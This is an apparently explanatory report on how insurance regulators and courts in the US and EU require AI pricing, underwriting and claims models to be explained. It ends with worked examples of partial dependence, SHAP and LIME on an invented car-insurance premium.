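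The regulation requires an insurer to have a governance framework that its board oversees and to report regularly to the division. The insurer must also keep an up-to-date inventory of the outside data and models it uses, record material changes and the reasons for them, and describe how it tests for unfair discrimination and what it does about the results. The regulation does not require a particular explanation method, but the insurer needs someone who knows what each material change to a model did so that it can justify the change.

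Mondaq wrote in 2026 that Colorado had yet to adopt rules to implement its legislation. That can't be true of the governance regulation, but Mondaq may have meant a separate rule on statistical testing, which the division published in draft in 2023. Most insurers don't collect applicants' race and ethnicity, so under the draft, life insurers would have estimated them from names and addresses, then compared approval rates and premiums between groups.

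In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers not to use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing unless they can establish that doing so does not unfairly or unlawfully discriminate. Under the letter's assessment, an insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference, and then for a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

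If a life insurer's model accepts 90% of applicants in one group and 72% in another, the adverse impact ratio is 72 divided by 90, or 0.8. This ratio is one of the measures the department suggests. It measures the gap but doesn't identify the cause, which might be smoking or a shopping score that correlates with race. To find a legitimate reason for the gap, the insurer has to know something about what drives the model's decisions.

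In addition to statistics, the department therefore wants insurers to be able to explain "at all times" how their AI systems operate and to describe the logical relationship between each variable and the person's risk. An insurer using a GLM with few variables can go through the coefficients one by one. If it uses a neural network with 300 inputs, it might have a plausible explanation for each input but still be unable to explain how the model combines them. New York's wording is stricter than the NAIC's, but the letter interprets existing law and is not a regulation.

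### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The main duties for such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

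If an insurer puts a pricing model into service before that date, the duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. An annual refit on new claims data that changes the coefficients but keeps the same inputs and structure seems unlikely to count, while replacing a GLM with a neural network probably would. The rule also gives insurers a reason to launch new systems before December 2027 and then avoid changing their design.

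The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both provider and deployer.

The provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it for ten years. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data and the test results. It must also include an assessment of which technical measures will help users interpret the outputs. Authorities can ask to see all of it.

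A high-risk system must also record events automatically while it runs, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Six months is short for life insurance, where a dispute about an application may begin years after the sale. The Act does not list every value a pricing system must log or require the provider to store an explanation with each output. A system could comply by recording that it produced a premium at 10:42 using version 3.1, but to reconstruct the premium later, the insurer would also need the applicant's data as they stood at that moment.

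The Act's transparency duty to deployers comes closest to requiring interpretability. A provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output. That qualification is open to interpretation, and the Act does not say whether a chart of SHAP values would be enough, or how faithful to the model it would have to be.

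Human oversight depends on the same information. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A life underwriter who sees only "decline, score 0.83" would struggle to do much of this. A list of reasons helps only if it is correct, because a convincing but false one could make the underwriter less likely to question the score.

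Before using a life or health pricing system, the deployer must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and report the results to the authority, which for most insurers will be their financial supervisor. The authority can examine the documentation and, if that and other tests are not enough, demand the source code. But no outside auditor has to approve the system first, because providers of this kind of system do their own conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

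### Which pricing models count as AI?

All these duties depend on whether a pricing model is an AI system. EIOPA's Opinion cites European Commission guidelines that exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition, as the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025), which represents the profession's national bodies, noted. The AAE asked for more clarity about the boundary with GLMs. Logistic regression is itself a GLM, which insurers can use to predict whether a customer will make a claim. It would be strange to exempt that model but treat a similar one that predicts the claim amount as high-risk.

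In April 2026 EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, wrote to the EU institutions asking them to clarify the AI Act. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), EIOPA argued that generalized linear models (GLMs), which insurers have used since the 1980s, are not autonomous. The Actuarial Association of Europe endorsed the letter and said the high-risk category could capture established, transparent methods that lack the opacity of more complex systems (AAE, 2026). EIOPA wrote to the Commission again on July 10, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

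The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. AAE (2026) responded by asking it to exclude GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate how factors such as smoking change the rate of death over time. The association also wanted classification to depend on how autonomous a system is and how much people oversee it, not on its statistical complexity.

These two requests conflict somewhat. Transparency is a good reason to treat a GLM differently from a neural network, but autonomy is not, because either can set premiums without human review. A neural network that advises an underwriter is arguably less autonomous than a GLM that sends quotes straight to a website. If duties depended on autonomy alone, the GLM could end up with more of them than the neural network, despite being more transparent.

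### EIOPA's Opinion and the IAIS paper

For car and home pricing and most claims tools, supervisors look to EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025 instead of the Act's high-risk duties. The Opinion says insurers should be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully, in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. Supervisors and auditors need a fuller explanation than customers do, including how the system behaves overall.

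EIOPA accepts that insurers may use post-hoc tools such as SHAP and LIME, but it wants them to document the tools' limits. US examiners could make the same practical demand. An actuary might write that the SHAP results compare each driver with a sample of 1,000 policyholders from 2025, that a different sample could change the ranking of the factors, and that the tool gives unstable results when two inputs are closely related. An auditor who reads this knows which tests to repeat and is less likely to take the ranking as fact than one who sees only the chart.

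The Opinion also calls for records of training data, test data and modelling methods, so that someone else can trace and reproduce the results. For a car premium, the insurer would keep the model version, the customer's data, the code that prepared the data and a record of any manual adjustment. If an auditor runs the old version on the old data and gets €612 again, the records are sound. The auditor then knows which model set the price, but not yet why it was €612 rather than €550.

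Generative AI makes this harder. The insurer may be unable to produce the same answer again, so it has to save the prompt, any documents the system consulted and the answer. Imsirovic told US regulators that a company will find the output harder to explain if it doesn't know which prompts its staff use.

EIOPA allows compensating controls, such as human oversight, but they must address the risk created by the missing explanation. Requiring a person to approve every quote from an opaque pricing model would add cost but little protection, because the reviewer has no correct price to compare each quote with.

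The IAIS takes much the same view in its July 2025 Application Paper for supervisors worldwide, which covers governance, robustness, transparency and fairness. The IAIS expects insurers to explain outcomes in a way that suits the audience, and supervisors to ask for more where AI could do more harm. Application papers explain how to apply the association's existing principles and do not set new requirements. This one matters most in countries that have no AI rules for insurance, where supervisors can use it to decide what to ask for.

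### Models bought from vendors

An insurer remains responsible for decisions made with a model it bought from a vendor. The NAIC, Colorado and New York take this position, and EIOPA and the IAIS expect the same. New York adds that an insurer cannot rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate.

Being responsible for a vendor's model doesn't give an insurer access to it, and a small insurer that buys a roof score used by 60 competitors can do little to make the vendor show it the model's weights. The NAIC's Model Bulletin suggests that, where possible, contracts should give insurers audit rights or the results of an independent audit, and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. Imsirovic told regulators that insurers can find it much harder to obtain testing rights and notice of important updates than to set up controls they run themselves.

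Under Version 7.0 of the Supplement, examiners may ask how an insurer gets enough evidence to monitor a vendor's model and how it finds out about material changes and incidents. If the insurer relies on a vendor newsletter, for example, the examiner would know that the insurer could be using a different model from the one it tested.

An insurer can get some evidence without seeing inside the model. Suppose it keeps photographs of 300 roofs that its own inspectors have visited, and runs them through the vendor's software every month. In May the software misjudges 12 roofs, and in June it misjudges 31. The insurer doesn't know what changed, but something probably did, and it can stop using the software's score to refuse renewals while it waits for an answer. This requires a contract that allows such tests and a person with authority to switch the score off.

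Regulators are also considering whether to deal with vendors more directly. Mondaq describes an NAIC framework for companies that supply data and models for pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing or fraud detection. The framework could lead to a model law in 2026 or 2027. It would avoid some duplication, since 60 insurers may now each ask the same vendor the same questions and get the same incomplete answers. No insurer can currently see how much of the market depends on that vendor's model.

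The EU has a stronger rule for high-risk systems. The AI Act requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. A life insurer that builds its pricing system around a vendor's health score can therefore cite a legal obligation when it asks how the score works, though the vendor may still dispute how much information the insurer needs.

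### A duty of effort or of result

European actuaries have argued that explainability should be a duty of effort rather than a duty of result, a distinction made in many European legal systems. A surgeon, for example, has a duty to provide competent treatment but does not promise a cure. When EIOPA consulted on its Opinion, the actuaries supported its proportionate approach and, according to AAE (2025), asked it not to impose the same governance burden on GLMs as on AI systems.

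There is a good case for a duty of effort. An insurer can control which explanation methods it tries and how carefully it tests them, but cannot guarantee that a complex model has an explanation that is both short and faithful. A strict duty of result could also penalize insurers for honest reporting. Suppose two insurers run SHAP and LIME on the same kind of model and, for a quarter of the premiums, the methods disagree about the main reason. The insurer that reports the disagreement would fail to provide a clear explanation, while the one that submits only the SHAP charts would appear to succeed.

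But a duty of effort can be too easy to meet. An insurer could commission three explanation tools, file the results and keep using a model that nobody understands. It might even have to explain less as its models became more opaque, since an insurer with a short GLM can always give the real reason for a price and would have no excuse for not doing so. Supervisors would also have to decide how much effort is enough, which is difficult when they have less expertise than the insurer they are examining.

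Whether supervisors should demand results or accept effort probably depends on what the insurer has to show. An insurer can keep an inventory, save the data behind a decision and report test results honestly, so supervisors can reasonably require it to do these things. Effort is a fairer standard for the faithfulness of an explanation, provided that failure has consequences. The insurer that found the disagreement over a quarter of its premiums should not be penalized for reporting it, but it should have to limit the model's use, add a control that addresses the problem or switch to a model it can explain. EIOPA comes close to this approach by accepting limited explainability and asking for other safeguards in return.

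## What reasons are owed to the person affected?

When an insurer rejects a customer or charges them more, the customer cannot demand the model inventory or test results that a supervisor can see. But the insurer often owes the customer a reason, and laws differ in the kind they require. A legal reason, such as a policy's exclusion of flood damage, justifies the decision under the policy or the law. A model explanation describes what affected the model's output, for example that a driver's postcode added €90 to the predicted cost of claims.

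A model's reason for flagging a claim and the insurer's decision on that claim can each be right when the other is wrong. Suppose a model flags a water-damage claim mainly because the customer filed it at two in the morning. A claims handler reads the file, finds that groundwater came up through the cellar floor, and refuses the claim because the policy excludes groundwater. The refusal is correct, although the time of filing was a poor reason to flag the claim.

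In health insurance, an accurate explanation of a model's prediction may not justify the insurer's decision. Suppose a model predicts that a stroke patient will be ready to leave a nursing home after 17 days, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. A chart accurately shows that the patient's age and difficulty walking drove the prediction. But if the policy covers nursing care for as long as the patient medically needs it, a prediction of how long similar patients stay does not justify ending the payments.

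In pricing, the two kinds of reason are harder to separate. A policy specifies which claims the insurer must pay, but nothing comparable specifies what a particular driver should pay, so the legal reason for a premium is often just that the insurer's rating plan produces it. A driver who suspects that the price depends on someone else's accident, or on a factor the law forbids, needs to know what information the model used.

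### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

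Health data have extra protection. A company that bases an automated decision on them needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. So a life insurer whose software rejects applicants because of their medical answers cannot rely on the contract alone.

Article 15 also entitles the person, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences.

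When a website rejects a car insurance application within seconds, the decision probably meets the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR. A quote €15 above the average may not affect the applicant enough to qualify. The article does not apply if an underwriter considers the file and makes the decision. Insurers therefore have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, but European data protection authorities have said that token involvement does not count.

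In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled out another way to avoid the article. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

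The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Without this ruling, the agency would have owed no explanation because it did not make the final decision. The lender could not have given one either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score.

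The ruling is about credit agencies, but insurers also buy scores, and its reasoning seems to fit a vendor whose health score determines the outcome of nearly every application at a life insurer. Applicants could then ask the vendor itself for an explanation. The reasoning fits less well if a vendor's fraud score is only used to refer a claim to an investigator, who then judges it independently.

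### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU said more about the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

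The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU set a different standard, holding that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced their result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the calculation. According to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand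 which of their data the company used and how.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A life insurer might write that it used the applicant's age, weight, smoking history and family history to set a premium of €48 a month, and that a non-smoker whose other answers were the same would have paid €31. The applicant learns more from this than from a page of coefficients, and can object if the insurer has wrongly recorded them as a smoker.

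An insurer must explain the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible post-hoc explanation from a separate tool is not enough if it does not match what the model did. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet that if the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, it had to explain how it reached the real one. In effect, the Court requires a degree of faithfulness to the model, though it does not use the term or say how to test for it.

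The customer still has little means of checking the explanation she receives. The GDPR lets her see and correct her data, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so she cannot count on getting what she would need to recalculate her score. An authority with access to the model could check a counterfactual by changing one input and rerunning the model. But a true counterfactual may omit other important factors. The life insurer's statement about smoking could be correct even if the applicant's postcode had added more to the premium, and an insurer that chooses which counterfactual to send may leave out those it finds awkward.

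A company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling the model a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

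This protection can take applicants years to enforce. The customer in the Austrian case won a final decision in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had told her enough. The Court ruled more than five years after that final decision.

The EU may still change these rights. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal that would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

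The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position would let a company treat a request for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as a series of near-identical requests meant only to cause harm. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current text applies until Parliament and the member states agree.

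### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even if a human makes the final decision. The official text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers a decision that a company makes based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

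A life insurer might answer that its model put the application in the highest risk band, that an underwriter reviewed and accepted the result, and that the main elements were diabetes and a recent hospital stay. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The article requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, not of the model's output, so the insurer might give the underwriter's medical reasons without saying what affected the score. The applicant would then not learn, for example, that the score depended mostly on their address.

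The European consumer organization BEUC argues for a fuller explanation in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying that people must learn enough to recognize a violation of their rights and react to it, including the system's purpose and the specific data it used. BEUC is a campaign group, but its reading fits the article's purpose better than one that allows an explanation to omit the score's main driver.

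Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the Article 86 right to an explanation does not cover car and home insurance pricing. The law firm William Fry notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, systems that insurers use only to manage claims are not high-risk either. A health insurer's customer could therefore have a right to an explanation of the premium but not of a refused claim, though the GDPR might still apply if software alone refused the claim. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

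It is less clear when the right starts. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, and most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. But they did postpone the high-risk classification that the right depends on, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, so an applicant whom an insurer refuses before December 2027 probably cannot use the right. The exemption for systems already in service also seems to cover the right, because the amended text on EUR-Lex exempts their operators from the whole regulation, not just the technical duties.

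### Adverse action notices in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has older rules about particular kinds of data. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to send an adverse action notice when it refuses or cancels cover, or charges more, at least partly because of a consumer report, which might contain a person's credit history or past claims. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

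The notice also says that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The federal act does not generally require the insurer to explain it either. A customer who orders the report may find a stranger's unpaid debt in it but not learn whether the debt affected the premium. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

A 2010 amendment requires a company that used a credit score to include the score in its notice, along with the key factors that lowered it. However, the act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict how people will handle credit, so it is doubtful whether the requirement covers a score designed to predict insurance claims.

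Some customers who pay more because of their credit get no notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a first quote can count as an increase, but only if it is higher than the price the insurer would have charged without considering credit. If that neutral price is $1,000 and a customer with average credit pays $1,000, the insurer owes no notice, even if someone with excellent credit would pay $850.

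State laws on insurance scores go further. Many follow a model act that the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, adopted in 2002 for personal insurance such as car and home cover. When an insurer takes an adverse action based on credit information, it must describe the main factors behind the decision, up to four. "Poor credit history" is too vague to meet this requirement. But insurers may use standard wording from credit agencies and vendors, so the explanations customers receive are often prewritten.

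### How a list of main factors is made

With a simple points-based score, an insurer can make the list by calculating the difference between the customer's points and a reference value for each factor. It then sorts the differences from largest to smallest and turns the top four into sentences. The table shows an invented customer with a score of 335.

| Factor | Customer's points | Maximum | Average | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
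|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 40 | 140 | 45 | 100 | 5 |
| Card balances | 60 | 150 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Payment history | 150 | 200 | 170 | 50 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 55 | 90 | 80 | 35 | 25 |
| Mix of accounts | 30 | 60 | 32 | 30 | 2 |

When the customer is compared with the maximum, the main problem is the age of the oldest account. When the customer is compared with the average customer, the main problem is card balances, and account age drops to fourth. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to different advice, since the customer can pay off a card but can only wait for an account to get older. The customer can't see this choice if the notice lists the factors without naming the reference value.

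The list also omits the size of each effect. The customer cannot tell that, compared with the average, card balances took six times as many points off the score as the age of the account did, or how many more points would have lowered the premium. The list also leaves out the fifth factor and anything outside the credit score, such as a general price increase in the customer's town. A model made of many decision trees may have no separate points to subtract, so the insurer needs a feature attribution method such as SHAP to estimate each factor's share.

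New York asks for more detail in its 2024 circular letter. When an insurer refuses an applicant or charges more, the state's Department of Financial Services expects the reasons to include all the information behind the decision and the specific source of that information. Insurers should also tell applicants whether they use AI, whether they use data from outside vendors, and that applicants can ask for the specific data that led to the decision. An insurer cannot justify a vague reason by saying that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary.

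A requirement to give "all the information" prevents an insurer from listing four factors and omitting an embarrassing fifth. It could also lead to a letter listing 300 inputs, which would help a customer about as little as the formula the CJEU considered insufficient. A useful letter would list the few largest influences first, with their sizes and the reference value, and attach the full data for anyone who wants to check them.

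### Refusals of medical care

The law usually requires health insurers to tell patients why they refused coverage. Under federal rules for most employer health plans, the plan must give specific reasons for a refusal and cite the plan terms behind them. If it says that care is not medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgment for that patient or offer to do so free of charge. Patients can also ask for any internal guideline or similar criterion that the plan relied on, but it is less clear whether that includes a model's prediction.

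California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the use of software in these decisions. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. An insurer's AI tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool. The law does not require insurers to explain the tool's output to patients, although California law already required them to give clinical reasons for a refusal.

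The ban on relying solely on group data plausibly means that the tool must take account of the patient's own record and that the professional must judge that patient's needs. It cannot forbid tools to learn from other patients, since every predictive model does so. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring how long reviewers spend on each file.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, concerns this kind of review. Patients' families and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that the company used the tool's predictions to stop paying for nursing care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for older people, and overrode the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage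 decisions and only helps staff and families plan care.

The complaint alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Those 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A successful appeal shows that the refusal was wrong under the coverage rules, but not how far the prediction was from the care the patient needed or whether the prediction caused the refusal.

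In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved on to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence.

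In February 2024 guidance, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a patient's care, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. They must first assess the patient's current condition.

A refusal letter might therefore cite the correct medical rule even if nobody had applied it to the patient. An accurate chart of what drove the prediction would not settle the contract claim either, because that claim depends on who made the decision. Records of how often staff departed from the predicted date, and what happened when they did, would be better evidence. The complaint alleges that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which for a 20-day stay would allow a difference of less than five hours either way.

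## How do explanation methods produce reasons for one decision?

Some models, such as neural networks and large sets of decision trees, have no separate points to compare. The usual explanation methods for these models alter the applicant's details, run the model on each altered version and compare the outputs. They don't require access to the model's internals, so they also work on a vendor's model with secret weights, provided the insurer can run that model as often as it likes.

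An invented car insurance premium shows how the methods work and why their answers differ. In euros a year, it is

premium = 400 + 100Y + 100P + 400YP

Y is 1 if the driver is under 25, P is 1 if the car is powerful, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction that applies only when both are 1, so a young driver with a powerful car pays much more than the two separate charges combined.

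| | Ordinary car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or over | €400 | €500 |
| Under 25 | €500 | €1,000 |

The applicant is under 25 and has a powerful car, so she pays €1,000. Of the insurer's customers, 20% are under 25 and 50% have powerful cars, and young customers are as likely as others to have one. The average premium is therefore 400 + 100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.2 × 0.5, or €510.

### Individual curves and partial dependence

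The simplest experiment takes one customer, changes one factor and leaves everything else alone. To study age, the software might run the model with ages from 18 to 90 and plot the premiums as a curve. Statisticians call this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of all customers' curves is a partial dependence curve:

PD(z) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(z, xᵢ)

Here f is the model, z is the factor value the software is testing, and xᵢ is customer i's other details. Σᵢ adds up the results for all N customers.

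In the example, each curve has only two points. Being under 25 raises the premium from €400 to €500 for someone with an ordinary car, and from €500 to €1,000 for someone with a powerful one. Half the customers have each kind of car, so the partial dependence curve rises from €450 to €750. This €300 rise is a correct average, but no customer's premium would change by that amount.

Opposite effects can cancel out in a partial dependence curve. Delcaillau and colleagues simulated a factor that raised the outcome in about half the cases and lowered it equally steeply in the rest, and its partial dependence curve was almost flat. The curves for individual cases showed both slopes.

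Actuaries can use these curves to check a model against what they know. In a model fitted to more than 600,000 French car insurance policies, Delcaillau and colleagues found the expected U shape, with more predicted claims for young and old drivers. Some individual curves for the most powerful cars were steeper than average between 18 and 25, one of them markedly so, which suggests the same interaction as in the invented premium. Kuo and Lupton plotted a neural network's predicted claim costs against car age. The costs fell until cars were about 18 years old and then rose, but the data included so few older cars that the rise meant little.

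### Shapley values and SHAP

The applicant pays €490 more than the average customer. A clerk guessing her premium could divide that difference between her age and her car by updating his guess as he learns about each. Knowing nothing about her, he guesses the average, €510. When he learns that she is under 25, he raises his guess to €750, which would be the average premium if every customer were under 25. When he learns about the car, he raises it to €1,000. Her age has added €240 and her car €250.

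If he learns about the car first, his guess rises only to €600, and her age then adds €400. The order matters because the €400 interaction counts in full only once he knows both facts. Kuo and Lupton demonstrate a method that uses a single order, but warn that another order could give different contributions.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. He averaged each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. For the applicant, youth gets (240 + 400) / 2, or €320, and the car gets (250 + 90) / 2, or €170. The two shares add up to the €490.

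With any number of factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value, the share that factor i receives.
- n is the number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that the clerk already knows, not including i, and |S| is how many it contains. Σ_S means adding up the results for every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the clerk's best guess when he knows only the factors in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is his guess once he also knows i.
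- The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

With two factors, both fractions are 1/2, as in the calculation above. One can also get the result without considering the order of the factors. Youth alone adds €240 to the average, and the car alone adds €90. The remaining €160 appears only when both facts are known, and the Shapley values split it equally between the two factors.

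*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this idea to predictive models under the name SHAP. The user supplies the model, the applicant's details and a set of reference cases, called background data, that is used to calculate the averages. SHAP returns a base value, here €510, and an amount for each factor in the same units as the premium.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions for explanations that add up factors in this way. The amounts must add up to the model's output, and a missing factor must get nothing. If the model changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other factors are, its amount must not fall. The first condition is easy to meet on its own, since an explanation that gave youth €490 and the car nothing would also meet it.

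The shares depend on the background data, just as a list of main factors depends on its reference value. If the insurer compared the applicant only with other young drivers, the base value would be €750. SHAP would then attribute the whole remaining €250 to the car and nothing to her age.

For a model without interactions, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the premium were just 400 + 100Y + 100P, SHAP would attribute 100 × (1 − 0.2) = €80 to youth and 100 × (1 − 0.5) = €50 to the car. An actuary could work this out from the coefficients and the averages, so SHAP adds little to a short GLM.

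Each extra factor doubles the number of sets, which passes a million at 20 factors. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard and describes faster versions, including Kernel SHAP for any model and Tree SHAP for decision trees. Many calculations also treat the factors as unrelated, which can distort the shares when the factors are related.

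### Five hundred reasons for one price

A US health insurance study shows what SHAP produces with thousands of inputs. In *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020) at the analytics company Lumiata used records from a population of 14 million members to predict how much employers' health plans would cost at renewal. They tested their method on 648 employer groups kept out of training.

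A boosted-tree model predicted each member's cost from 3,996 inputs, such as past costs, diagnoses and prescriptions. A second model then adjusted the group's average predicted cost using seven inputs, including members' average age and the group's growth. The final predictions had an average error 20% lower than those of the insurer's own model, although the insurer's model predicted a slightly different measure of cost and was marginally better at ranking the groups.

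Kshirsagar and colleagues used SHAP to divide each prediction among the model's inputs, in dollars per member per month. They often needed up to 500 inputs to account for 95% of a group's predicted cost, and the inputs varied from group to group. They still concluded that such models can be about as interpretable as actuarial models, which use dozens of rating factors.

An employer who asks why the premium went up can't do much with 500 reasons, even if the amounts add up and an analyst could search the list for a surprising item. Grouping the reasons under headings such as "diabetes" or "hospital stays" would shorten the list, but the employer would then have to trust whoever chose the headings. For the insurer's underwriters, Lumiata proposed a much simpler traffic light that turned green when the model's output supported offering a lower price.

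A SHAP amount measures how much an input moved the prediction, not how much the insurer will spend on that item. Kshirsagar and colleagues also imagined using these amounts to adjust for price changes. If the diabetes drug glipizide became 20% cheaper, the insurer could cut the SHAP amounts for glipizide costs by 20%. But spending on the drug signals that a member has diabetes, so those amounts may include the predicted cost of clinic visits and hospital stays, which the lower drug price wouldn't reduce.

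### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a different approach, called LIME. It fits a short formula that imitates the model only for cases similar to the applicant's. The software creates altered versions of the applicant, records the model's output for each, and gives more weight to those that are closer to her. It then chooses the formula by solving

ξ(x) = arg min over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

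- x is the applicant, f is the model and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.
- G is the family of simple formulas to choose from, usually weighted sums, and g is one of them. "Arg min" means the g that makes the total in brackets as small as possible.
- πₓ gives each altered case z its weight. A common choice is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as cases get further away.
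- L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant. It is the sum, over all the altered cases, of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid formulas with more than a chosen number of factors.

Suppose the software runs the invented premium once for each of the four possible drivers and counts each changed factor as one unit of squared distance. With σ at about 0.85, the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the cases with one change have a weight of 1/4, and the case with both changes has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum is

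144 + 420Y + 420P

This gives €984 for the applicant, close to the real €1,000. For an older driver with an ordinary car, it gives €144 instead of €400, but LIME is only meant to be accurate near the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this local fit and showing it to the user. The coefficients also depend on σ. If all four cases had equal weight, each coefficient would be 300.

LIME gives youth and the car equal weight because the premium formula treats them alike. SHAP gives youth almost twice as much weight as the car because young drivers are rarer among the insurer's customers than drivers with that kind of car.

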